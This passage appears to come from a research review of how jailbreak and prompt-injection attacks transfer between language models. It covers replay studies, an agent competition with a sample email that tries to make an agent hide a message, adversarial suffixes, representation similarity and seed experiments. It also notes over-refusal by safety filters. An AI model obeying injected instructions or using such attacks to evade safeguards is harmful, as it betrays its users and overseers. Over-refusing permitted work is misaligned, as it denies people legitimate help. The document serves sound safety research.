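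Each collection includes prompts that failed on the model they were made for, so these figures are baseline transfer rates. On average, 33.7% of the Gemma 3 prompts succeeded on Gemma 3 and 2.4% succeeded on Gemma 4. The carry-over rate from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was therefore at most about 7%, which assumes that every prompt that succeeded on Gemma 4 had also worked on Gemma 3.

The last column shows that about half of the replayed prompts got past refusal on Gemma 1 and a little under half on Gemma 3. Most of the resulting answers were harmless, but the first version of Mitra's paper counted every non-refusal as a success. In the November 2026 revision, Mitra calculates that this overstated harmful transfer by a factor of 6 to 16.

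Gemma 1 and Gemma 3 refused only about half of these prompts, which suggests that an unusual structure alone is not enough to make them refuse. Gemma 4 refused 82–86%. It may be better at recognizing disguised harmful requests, or it may have learned to refuse disguised requests whether or not they are harmful. The test did not include harmless requests in the same disguises, which would have distinguished these explanations.

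Gemma 4's improvement over Gemma 3 varied by subject. Prompts about cybercrime succeeded 83% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2% on Gemma 4, while the rate for misinformation fell only from 80% to 53%, with large differences between runs. Because the search could combine any tactic with any category of harm, both rates would probably have fallen steeply if Gemma 4 had just become better at recognizing disguised requests. The pattern looks more like a change in which subjects the model refuses.

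The harmful-answer rates come from a weak judge. Mitra had a larger model review 52 responses that the first judge had scored highly. The larger model confirmed 34 of 46 harmful labels, and overall agreement on harm was only slightly better than chance. The two judges agreed on refusals 96% of the time. The ranking of the generations is also uncertain because each model had only three runs, although Gemma 3 had the highest success rate in the plain test too.

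### Strong and weak sources

Attack prompts often transfer from well-defended models to weaker ones, but seldom in the other direction. The most detailed evidence comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results of a public competition run in partnership with AI companies and government institutes.

The competition tested indirect prompt injection, not jailbreaks. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI agent reads while it works. For example, a user might ask an agent to check for urgent emails, and one of the emails might contain text that tries to make the agent hide an important message. The user's request is innocent, and to resist the attack the model has to recognize that the instruction comes from someone with no right to give it. That is a different task from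 recognizing a harmful request, so the results provide evidence about how attacks transfer but almost none about what triggers a refusal.

In all, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Most scenarios required the agent to carry out the harmful action and conceal it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues then picked 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and replayed them on the original 13 models and two others.

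| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | (source) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry with hidden instructions on web pages. Attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded on DeepSeek-R1.

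Some asymmetry is unavoidable. Suppose researchers try the same prompts on models A and B, and that $a$ of them succeed on A, $b$ on B and $k$ on both. The two carry-over rates are

$$C_{A \to B} = \frac{k}{a} \qquad\qquad C_{B \to A} = \frac{k}{b}$$

so the first divided by the second is always $b/a$. Say that 10 prompts in 100 succeed on a strong model and 50 on a weak one. If the two models' failures were completely unrelated, 5 prompts would succeed on both. Half of the strong model's prompts would carry over to the weak model, and a tenth of the weak model's prompts would carry over to the strong one. Lopsided rates like these need no shared weakness and no special quality in the prompts.

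Nobody had attacked Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, during the competition. In the replay, 16% of all the attacks worked on it, compared with at least 44% of those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the model most resistant to attack. Dziemian and colleagues infer that the attacks that broke Opus 4.5 exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, whereas attacks on weak models rely on simpler strategies.

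The attackers' skill could produce the same pattern. Only 44 of the replayed attacks were recorded on Claude Opus 4.5, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the whole competition. People who could break the hardest model may have written attacks that were better in every respect. Participants could also move between models and reuse what had worked, so an attack recorded on one model may have been developed on another. Dziemian and colleagues warn that this may inflate the transfer rates.

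They also replayed each attack on the model it was made for, which few transfer studies do. Many attacks failed the second time. The rerun success rate was 50% or more for the Claude and GPT models, about the same as for less robust models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, so some recorded successes were probably due to luck.

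These rerun rates, rather than 100%, are the baseline for judging transfer. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on other models, so they may have worked more reliably on some of those models than on Opus 4.5 itself.

The evidence for jailbreaks proper is similar but less complete. *ICON* (2026) replayed prompts that had succeeded on Claude 4.5, and they got harmful answers from GPT-4o 95.9% of the time and from Llama 4 92.3% of the time. Prompts that had worked on GPT-4o succeeded less often on Qwen-Max, at 67.9%. These figures would be more informative alongside the success rate of an average prompt on each target model.

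*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research with its own experiments, replayed 13 kinds of attack from four source models on three other models, all of them open. Average success on the targets varied more than tenfold with the type of attack, from 3.7% for prompts written in cipher to 43.4% for an attack that relies on heavy automated search. Prompts that use persuasion averaged 35.8%, and prompts that present the harmful request as part of a harmless task averaged 32.3%.

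For three of the attacks, *SoK* reports that prompts did better on the targets than on their sources, with an average ratio of target success to source success above 1. It attributes this to prompts that fail on a well-defended source but still work on a weaker target. This surely happens, but the averages exaggerate it. The highest ratio, 2.62, belongs to an attack that succeeded only 11.4% of the time on the targets. According to the survey's main results, the same attack succeeded 26% of the time on average across the four sources, but only 2.5% of the time on one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Dividing by such a small number gives a very large ratio, which can pull up the average even though the attack did less than half as well overall on the targets as on the sources.

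The asymmetry also helps to explain the dispute over machine-found strings. Vicuna and Guanaco are weakly defended, while Llama 2, Gemma and Claude 2 are better defended. Transfer from weak models to strong ones should be low, as Zou and colleagues found on Claude 2 and Meade and colleagues found on Llama 2. The asymmetry doesn't explain as well why strings made on the preference-optimized models also failed to transfer consistently. An automated search may find quirks of one model, while a person who defeats a strong model with readable text has probably written something that works more generally.

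### Commercial systems

Replays on commercial products give the most varied results. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) took 40 of its most successful attacks on the open model gpt-oss-120b and replayed them on commercial models. The attacks drew harmful answers 70% of the time from both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 15–17.5% of the time from two Claude models. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks made for an open Qwen model transferred at average rates of 20.8% to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% to GPT-4.1 and 36.2% to Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with up to 60.6% to open models.

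Both studies found the least transfer to Claude, but neither can show that Claude's safety training is the reason. A prompt sent to a commercial model goes to a whole system, in which the company may add hidden instructions to the conversation, screen the prompt with a guard model before the main model reads it, and screen the answer before the user sees it. Wu and colleagues list such filters, along with differences in size and training, among several possible causes of the weaker transfer to closed models, but did not test any of them separately.

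A filter can make a vulnerable model look robust. Suppose a model would answer 60% of a set of replayed prompts, but a guard model in front of it blocks 90% of them regardless of how the main model would respond. The measured transfer rate is then 6%. If a company puts the same guard model in front of two different models, it will block the same prompts for both, and an outsider may conclude that the two models' refusals respond to the same features.

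Filters also refuse harmless requests, and these refusals too look like the model's own. Anthropic says in its documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 that the classifiers around the model still block some harmless or borderline uses, because it wanted a wider safety margin given the model's greater abilities in computer security. The classifiers do this less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than the safeguards on Claude Opus 5. A test of over-refusal on this system would measure the classifiers and the model together. Anthropic also reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This does not establish a low transfer rate, since less serious jailbreaks could exist.

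Companies and outsiders sometimes disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its release, and that Anthropic responded that it was not a real jailbreak.

Commercial systems also change without notice. Zou and colleagues shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, so the companies could act on them. Anyone who replayed the strings later may have been testing a system that already blocked those specific strings. Meade and colleagues based their conclusions on open models for this reason, and because they did not know which filters and hidden instructions the commercial models used. A low success rate for replayed prompts on a patched system could simply mean that the company has seen those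 prompts before. It would not show that the model has become better at recognizing harm, or that a new prompt of the same kind would fail.

The same problem affects comparisons across releases. According to 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, 130 of the jailbreaks in its catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last count is low partly because 0DIN lost access to the model before it finished testing, and the counts mean little without the number of prompts tried. Even with complete data, the decline can overstate how much harder the newer models are to break with new prompts, because older prompts become less effective as developers learn about them.

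Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the user or tester can often turn this off. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues turned it off for most models, so the results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 may not hold for the same models with reasoning on. They compared variants with and without reasoning only for Kimi K2, where the replayed attacks succeeded 30% of the time on the variant that reasons and 35% on the one that does not.

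Reasoning can have larger effects, in either direction. In a September 2026 test of one undisclosed prompt on 23 models, the success rate was 84–100% on the nine most vulnerable models and zero on the newest Anthropic ones. Turning on reasoning cut the rate from 99% to 24% on one model but raised it from 92% to 99% on another. A transfer rate for a model with a reasoning mode is therefore incomplete without the setting used. Reasoning might help a model work out the request behind a disguised prompt, which would make its refusals depend more on the harm itself. It might equally help the model notice that the prompt looks like a jailbreak, and a replay test would record the same refusal in both cases.

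## Which models share jailbreaks, and why

Jailbreaks transfer much more often between some pairs of models than others. Two models might share jailbreaks because their developers taught them to refuse in similar ways, or because they process text in similar ways, whatever their safety training was. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) argue for the second explanation, that transfer comes from shared representations and not from incidental flaws in safety training. The paper is the final version of their 2025 study of jailbreak strength, and its claim is bolder than the earlier version's.

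The study covered 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The prompts came from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which applies 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. Every model answered each of the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times, for about two million responses in all. The prompts weren't written for any particular one of these models, so either model in a pair can serve as the source, which gives 380 ordered pairs.

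### Comparing how models group harmless prompts

As a model processes a prompt, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called the token's representation at that layer. These lists are hard to compare between models because they may have different lengths, and the fifth number in one model doesn't correspond to the fifth number in another. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts have similar representations within each model.

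They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the representation of each prompt's last token, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt $p$ they then listed the 100 other prompts with the nearest representations. If $N_A(p)$ is the list for model A and $N_B(p)$ the list for model B, the similarity of the two models is

$$m(A,B) = \frac{\sum_p |N_A(p) \cap N_B(p)|}{\sum_p |N_A(p) \cup N_B(p)|}$$

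The numerator is the number of neighbours on both lists, and the denominator is the number on at least one. Suppose each list had only three places and the prompt asked for a bread recipe. Model A's nearest prompts are about cake, soup and yeast, and model B's are about cake, soup and ovens. The lists share two of the four different prompts, so the overlap for the bread prompt is 2/4, or 0.5.

With lists of 100, a similarity of 0.5 means the two models share about 67 neighbours per prompt. Lists drawn at random would share about one. Few pairs in the study scored above 0.5.

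The measure does not depend on the coordinates a model uses, so rotating all of a model's representations or doubling their size leaves every list unchanged. Angell and colleagues chose the layer four-fifths of the way through each model because it predicted transfer best. This choice probably makes the relation look a little stronger than it would on new models.

The measure used harmless prompts so that refusals could not affect it directly. At a February 2026 seminar, Angell (2026) argued that this makes a correlation with jailbreaks more informative, since the measure contains no information about how the models treat harmful requests. An audience member objected that the same Llama model before and after refusal training would group harmless prompts almost identically yet refuse very differently. Angell accepted that such a counterexample was possible.

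### Predicting success on one model from strength on another

Angell and colleagues measured transfer by the area under the ROC curve, which shows how well a prompt's strength (its average score) on the source predicts its success on the target. For example, if five prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on the source, and only the 0.9 and 0.4 prompts succeed on the target, there are six ways to pair a prompt that succeeds with one that fails. The successful prompt is the stronger one on the source in five of those pairs, so the area is 5/6, or about 0.83.

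A high value means that a prompt's strength on the source model is a good guide to whether it succeeds on the target, even if few prompts transfer. For example, the value is close to 1 if only 1% of the prompts succeed on the target but they are the strongest 1% on the source. This is what "strong transfer" means in this study, and success rates in the benchmark were fairly low. Angell and colleagues averaged the value over the two directions, which hides any tendency for prompts to transfer better from strong models to weak ones than the other way round.

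In this sample, no pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Angell called the overall correlation loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, where transfer rose roughly linearly with similarity. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. Six models make only 15 pairs, which is little evidence for a linear trend.

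The whole sample also supplies only 190 distinct points from its 380 ordered pairs, because the similarity and the averaged transfer figure are the same in both directions. Each model contributes to 19 of those points.

A more serious problem is that models with similar representations tend to come from the same family. A developer often trains these models on the same data or trains one to imitate another, and probably reuses safety data as well. Models with similar representations therefore tend to have similar safety training too, and the correlation can't show which of the two produces the shared jailbreaks.

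Work on fine-tuned copies of a single model has the same limitation. *One Leak Away* (2025) describes classifiers that use only the original model's representations to predict whether a jailbreak prompt will transfer to a fine-tuned descendant. For descendants of Llama 2 7B Chat, accuracy levelled off at around 75% or higher when the classifiers used representations from about the fifteenth layer onward. The researchers trained the classifiers on some descendants and tested them on another, so the signal was not specific to one copy. But a descendant inherits its parent's safety training along with its representations.

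### Training one model to resemble another

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more similar and checked whether transfer increased. They used distillation, training the model that was the source of the jailbreaks (the student) to imitate the answers of the target model (the teacher). The student trained on the teacher's answers to harmless requests and never saw how the teacher responds to a harmful one. The training data also included some of the student's own refusals, because this kind of training tends to destroy a model's safeguards without them.

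They did this for three pairs of models from different families, and similarity rose in all three. The largest gain came when Qwen 2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models' lists of 100 neighbours shared about 59 prompts, up from about 44. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within a family hardly changed similarity.

Transfer also rose in all three pairs. Angell and colleagues measured it by averaging the success on the teacher of prompts that were strong on the student, a graded version of the carry-over rate. The average increased both for the benchmark prompts and for automatically generated strings targeting the student. The gains were small for the smallest models and larger for the biggest pair. In the final paper, they conclude that distillation "systematically increases transfer", though three pairs are limited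 evidence for a systematic effect.

Unlike the correlation, the experiment rules out shared family history and shared safety data as explanations for the increase that occurred during it. The students kept their pretraining and original safety training, and they received no new refusals from the teacher.

The teacher did not change while the student was trained, so its answers to the benchmark prompts stayed the same, apart from random variation. Transfer of those prompts could rise only because the training changed which of them were strong on the student. The student might have picked up the teacher's weaknesses or lost weaknesses that the teacher never had.

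Before distillation, one well-known role-play jailbreak had an average strength of almost 0.9 on the student, Qwen 2.5 7B, but worked poorly on the teacher, Llama 3.1 8B. After distillation, the student largely resisted it. When a prompt like this stops working on the student, it drops out of the average, so measured transfer goes up even though no prompt has become more dangerous to the teacher. The strings made for the student are better evidence of shared weaknesses, because the researchers made a new set after distillation and the new strings worked more often on the teacher.

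Imitation also changes much more than the neighbour lists. A student may copy the teacher's tone, caution and readiness to follow odd instructions, and any of these could affect jailbreaks even if representations had no special role. A useful control would have been to train the same student on another model's answers and test whether jailbreaks still transferred better to the original target. At the seminar, a questioner suggested that extra training of any kind might have made the Qwen student more robust. Angell replied that they lacked the evidence to tell whether the robustness came from extra training in general or was learned from the teacher.

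Angell compared the result to an earlier finding called subliminal learning. In that experiment, a model prompted to love owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model, the student, developed a preference for owls after training on them. In both experiments, the student acquired behaviour that people can't see in the training examples.

### Persona prompts and ciphers

Angell and colleagues report in the final paper that persona prompts transferred far more often than ciphers. They use "persona" broadly, to include prompts that set up a hypothetical situation and prompts that another model has rewritten to appeal to authority or to an educational purpose. They see the difference in transfer as support for their account, because persona prompts are ordinary language, which all models represent in similar ways, while a cipher exploits some quirk of one model.

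More mundane explanations probably account for part of the gap. Persona prompts were also the most successful kind overall, and a prompt that works on most models will appear to transfer well even if the models fail independently.

Ciphers can fail without any refusal when the model misreads them, and some of the 20 models have a billion parameters or fewer. In an example from Angell, a model misread a request for malicious software that had all its vowels removed, and explained an ordinary way to log in to a remote computer. Non-refusal rates for each kind of prompt would show how much of the difference comes from models that could not read the text.

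Angell also doubts that a single mechanism explains every jailbreak. Persona prompts seem to set a model's helpfulness against its safety training, a conflict Wei and colleagues called competing objectives, whereas machine-found strings seem to interfere with refusal more directly. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery lean towards a shared mechanism in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, because a correction derived from one type of jailbreak and applied to a model's activations also weakened quite different types.

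### Machine-found strings and the refusal direction

Adversarial suffixes are the easiest jailbreaks to study inside a model, because the request stays the same and only the ending changes. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) examined Qwen 2.5, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3.2 in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. The later version of their study used 10,000 suffixes for each model, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They tried each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

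Most of the study concerns transfer from one request to another on the same model. It tests transfer between models on only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

Ball and colleagues worked with the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Let $v$ be that direction, $a$ the model's activation for a request alone, and $a'$ its activation once the string follows the request. The push measures how far the string moves the activation against the refusal direction:

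$$\text{push} = a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$$

The orthogonal shift is the size of whatever movement is left over, at right angles to $v$:

$$\text{shift} = \left\| (a' - a) - \frac{(a' - a)\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v \right\|$$

In two dimensions, let $v = (1, 0)$ and suppose a string moves the activation from $(5, 1)$ to $(2, 3)$. The push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 2. A third quantity, $a \cdot v$, measures how strongly the request points towards refusal without the string, and here it is 5.

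Ball and colleagues fitted a statistical model that uses all three quantities to predict whether a string succeeds. The table shows how much the log-odds of success change when one quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. A value of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a value of 3 by about 20.

| Model | Push away from refusal | Request's alignment with refusal | Orthogonal shift |
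|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.05 | −1.29 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna | 3.45 | −4.85 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 | 3.61 | −1.38 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.06 | −0.18 (not significant) | 0.53 |

Of the three quantities, the push has the largest effect on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own alignment with refusal matters more. Together with their interactions, they explain 50–69% of the variation in success on Qwen, Vicuna and Llama 2, but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

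The paper's first version listed the orthogonal shift among three properties that correlate strongly with transfer. In the later analysis, a larger shift taken alone still goes with more success on all four models. But when the analysis also includes the push, the effect of the shift becomes small, and it turns negative on Vicuna and Llama 2. This is probably because strings that move the activation a long way tend to move it in every direction, so the effect seen for the shift alone is actually due to the push.

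How similar two requests are in meaning predicts very little about whether a string made for one will work on the other, which suggests that strings don't work by exploiting a subject. In the first version of the study, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity multiplied the odds of transfer by 1.4 to 1.5 on Vicuna. On Llama 2 the factor was 1.2 or 0.86, depending on how the researchers measured meaning. An equally large increase in push by itself multiplied the odds by about 18 on Vicuna and 35 on Llama 2, although the comparison is rough because the two analyses differ. Meade and colleagues had already found that strings made for one set of requests also worked on requests about unrelated subjects. In Ball and colleagues' data, some strings even failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others.

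Refusals may still respond to harm. The string leaves the harmful request in place and weakens the model's tendency to refuse it, so how the string works may not depend on the subject of the request. The refusal direction also can't show whether refusals respond to harm or to alarming vocabulary, because Ball and colleagues derived it from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, in which the two usually occur together.

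Two experiments tested whether these relations are causal. Ball and colleagues reworded each request in ten ways. As expected, versions closer to the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2). They also adjusted the automated search to favour a larger push. Success on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell below 1.4% when they favoured the push too heavily. The push apparently does help cause success, though only modestly on that model.

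Strings made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than strings made on Qwen did on Llama 3.2. This matches the asymmetry in replay tests, because Llama 3.2 is the harder of the two to jailbreak. For strings going from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the push and the request's alignment predicted success much as they had within Qwen. In the other direction, so few strings succeeded that no effects were significant.

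### Why attacks on internal activations rarely transfer

Attacks that act directly on a model's representations usually don't transfer to other models, even if shared representations explain why other attacks do. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why text jailbreaks can transfer between language models, while two earlier teams had found that image jailbreaks almost never transfer between models that accept both images and text. The explanation distinguishes attacks on the input, which every model reads, from attacks on a model's internal activations.

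They illustrate the difference with a model so simple that they can prove the result. It turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and computes its output from that with a list of weights $w$:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Two models can compute the same outputs with different internal coordinates. If one has representation $\phi(x)$ and weights $w$, the other can have representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel when the weights are applied to the representation, so any altered text that jailbreaks one model also jailbreaks the other.

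Now suppose that the attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ to the first model's representation. The output changes by $w \cdot \delta$. Adding the same $\delta$ inside the second model changes its output by

$$(Q^{T}w)\cdot\delta = w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

If $w = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = (1, 0)$, the attack moves the first model's output by 1. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, $Q\delta$ is $(0, 1)$ and the second model's output does not move. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second model, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a model of 8 billion parameters, this fraction is a little over 1%, and the second model's output is equally likely to move in the same direction as the first's or in the opposite direction.

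Real models behaved much as this predicts. Gupta and colleagues trained attack vectors that enter a language model in place of ordinary tokens, then fed them to other models with representations of the same length. The vectors mostly had no effect on those models, but they were also unreliable on the models they were made for, which weakens the comparison. The same kind of attack transferred consistently between 13 versions of one Llama model, saved at different stages of fine-tuning on different data.

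In the text experiment, strings were made on two image-and-text models at a time and tested on 14 others, without any images. A single string's success rate could range from 0 to 100% across those models, and strings seemed to do better on models built on the same language model as the source. Text attacks can transfer, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that they usually will.

Image jailbreaks did not transfer between the models that Gupta and colleagues tested. In each model, a separate component converts pictures into activations for the language model, and no two models' components did this in a similar way. When the researchers bypassed that component and attacked those activations directly, the attacks did transfer.

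The first version of the paper treats aligned representations as one of possibly several conditions that allow such attacks to transfer. The later abstract, under the title *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls alignment "the deciding mechanism".

### Different kinds of similarity

Angell and colleagues attribute transfer to similar representations, while Gupta and colleagues find that attacks on representations don't transfer between separately developed models. These claims don't necessarily conflict, because "similar" means something different in each.

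Nearest-neighbour lists record which prompts lie close together, but not their coordinates. An attack vector can transfer between two models only if their coordinates match, and the coordinates can differ even when the neighbour lists are the same. Similarly, turning a map upside down leaves every town next to the same neighbours, but moving "two inches to the right" now leads somewhere else.

Gupta and colleagues compared models using two measures. Average cosine similarity is high only if the models' coordinates match. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall arrangement of the prompts and, like the neighbour lists, does not change under rotation. Fine-tuned versions of one model scored above 0.9 on cosine similarity and above 0.99 on CKA. Separately developed models scored below 0.05 on cosine similarity, but their CKA ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99, so some of them arranged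 text in nearly the same way while using entirely different coordinates.

Both findings hold in the simple model. If $Q$ is a rotation, it preserves every distance, so the two models have identical neighbour lists and a similarity of exactly 1. Text attacks then transfer perfectly between them, but vector attacks almost never do. Ball and colleagues' results are also consistent with this model. Text passes through each model's own layers, so it only has to move each model's vector away from that model's own refusal direction, and the two vectors don't need to match.

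The simple model can also explain the dissimilar pairs of models with strong transfer. If $Q$ stretches some dimensions and shrinks others, distances change and the neighbour lists may disagree, but the outputs stay the same, so text attacks still transfer.

Disagreement remains over safety training. In the simple model, $\phi$ is how a model represents text and $w$ is how its refusals depend on that representation. The neighbour lists measure only $\phi$. Two models with the same $\phi$ but different $w$ would have a similarity of 1 and could still refuse different prompts, like the Llama before and after refusal training that the questioner described. Angell and colleagues found no such pair among their 20 models, but their most similar models mostly came from the same developers, who had probably given them similar $w$ too. Llama 2 7B Chat and Meade and colleagues' imitation of it come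 closer to such a pair, since they shared a base model but the imitation did not share the original's resistance to machine-found strings.

Released models almost never differ in only one of these respects, so separating their effects requires models trained for that purpose, for instance by repeating the same training with different random seeds.

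## Retraining the same model to see which jailbreaks still work

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues reported giving identical safety training to 150 small models, some of which differed only in the random choices made during pretraining. Models pretrained separately on the same data failed on noticeably different jailbreak prompts, so safety training alone does not determine which jailbreaks work.

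### The 150 models

The base models came from *DataDecide* (2025), which tested how well small experiments predict which pretraining data will work best. It covers 25 data recipes, each combining a body of text with choices about filtering, duplicates and mixing. It includes three pretraining runs per recipe, each training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The runs differ in their random seed, a number used to randomize the model's initial parameters and the order of its training text.

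Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, using two post-training seeds that changed only the order of the training examples, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, or about 9.6 million in all. The prompts came from public benchmarks and were not written for these particular models. Of these prompts, 1,212 place one of 300 harmful requests inside one of 91 human-written templates, and the other 2,000 come from WildJailbreak.

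### Measuring whether two models fail on the same prompts

For every pair of models, Chang and colleagues computed the correlation $r$ between the two models' non-refusal rates across all the prompts. Suppose one model's rates on three prompts are 90%, 50% and 10%, and another's are 80%, 40% and 0%. The second model refuses more often, but the correlation is exactly 1 because its rate is 10 points lower on every prompt. So $r$ measures whether the same prompts tend to work on both models, regardless of how often each model refuses overall.

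Sampling noise keeps even identical models below 1. To measure it, the researchers split each model's responses to each prompt into two halves of ten and correlated the halves. If the halves correlate at $h$, the reliability of all 20 responses is

$$\rho = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

and the corrected correlation between models $a$ and $b$ is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a \rho_b}}$$

For example, halves that correlate at 0.896 give a reliability of 0.945, which is typical of these models. In a group of twelve models from one recipe, those built on the same pretraining run had an average raw correlation of 0.930. Dividing by 0.945 gives 0.984, so most of the shortfall from 1 was noise. Models from different runs had a raw correlation of 0.767, which the correction raises to 0.81, so noise explains only a small part of their shortfall.

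### Which prompts break a model

The table gives averages over all 25 recipes. All of the models had the same safety data.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Carry-over rate | Best template stays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data and run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

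The carry-over rate here counts only reliable jailbreaks, meaning prompts that a model answers at least 90% of the time. It is only 75% for two copies of the same run because many prompts are close to that threshold, so a prompt at 90% on one copy may be at 85% on the other. But in 240,825 comparisons between two copies of a run, only one prompt had a rate of at least 90% on one copy and at most 10% on the other.

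A typical model reliably answered about 22% of the prompts, so if the models' failures were unrelated, about 22% of reliable jailbreaks would carry over. In fact, 58.7% carried over even between models that shared neither data nor training run. Much of the overlap is therefore common to all the models. It could come from their shared safety data, or from some prompts being stronger and some requests milder than others.

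To remove that common part, Chang and colleagues estimated how strong each template was on each model and how readily the model refused each request, then subtracted both effects. The remainders measure how much better or worse than expected a template worked with a particular request. They correlated at 0.946 for copies of one run, 0.421 for different runs on the same data, and 0.365 for runs on different data. Largely the same templates were strong across models, but the combinations of template and request that worked unusually well were mostly specific to a run. This is hard to reconcile with every model having learned exactly the same cue from the safety data. The models could still have learned the same broad cue, such as harm, but detect it in different texts.

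Retraining a model would do little to stop an attacker who has strong prompts. For the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model, the average non-refusal rate was only 7% lower, in relative terms, on a model trained on the same data in a separate run, and 8% lower on a model trained on different data. This fits the finding by Angell and colleagues that strong jailbreaks transfer best.

The small effect of data may be partly because many of the recipes are filtered versions or mixtures of the same few collections. One recipe kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated highest for educational quality. Models from different runs of that recipe correlated at 0.794 with each other, but at only 0.647 with models from other recipes. For that recipe, changing the data mattered almost as much as changing the run.

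### How often a model breaks

The average non-refusal rate over all the jailbreak prompts depended more on the data. Chang and colleagues divided the variance of this average across the 150 models into three parts:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

A data recipe can change the average rate this much and still have little effect on the correlation. If it raises the rates on all prompts by about the same amount, jailbreaks succeed more often, but the prompts that worked best before still work best.

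The ranking is uncertain because the intervals overlap so much, and it also depends on the judge. When Qwen3Guard, another guard model, labeled the responses, the data's share fell to 23% and the run's rose to 49%. On harmless prompts the run accounted for 72% and the data for 12%, so over-refusal may depend especially on chance events in pretraining. There is good evidence that pretraining data has a larger role in how often a model breaks than in which prompts break it, but the evidence doesn't establish that data is the largest influence on how often it breaks.

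The distinction helps explain why baseline transfer rates differ between targets. Two targets whose weaknesses match the source's equally well can have different rates if one fails more often because of its pretraining data.

These differences were modest, however. After correcting for the judge's errors, the average rate ranged from about 21% to 36% across the 150 models. Replay tests on released models have found rates from near zero to more than 90%, and that range is far too wide to come from retraining variation alone. Such variation also can't explain the low transfer between Gemma generations, where at most about 7% of the prompts that worked on Gemma 3 also worked on Gemma 4. This comparison is rough, because Mitra's prompts came from a search on one model and had to produce harmful answers.

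### Rerunning pretraining from the same seed

A new seed changes both the initial parameters and the order of the training text. To find out whether either one determines a model's weaknesses, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed. The reruns had the same initial parameters, data and order, but ran on different hardware and slightly different software. Even on identical hardware, graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and rounding then makes the totals differ slightly.

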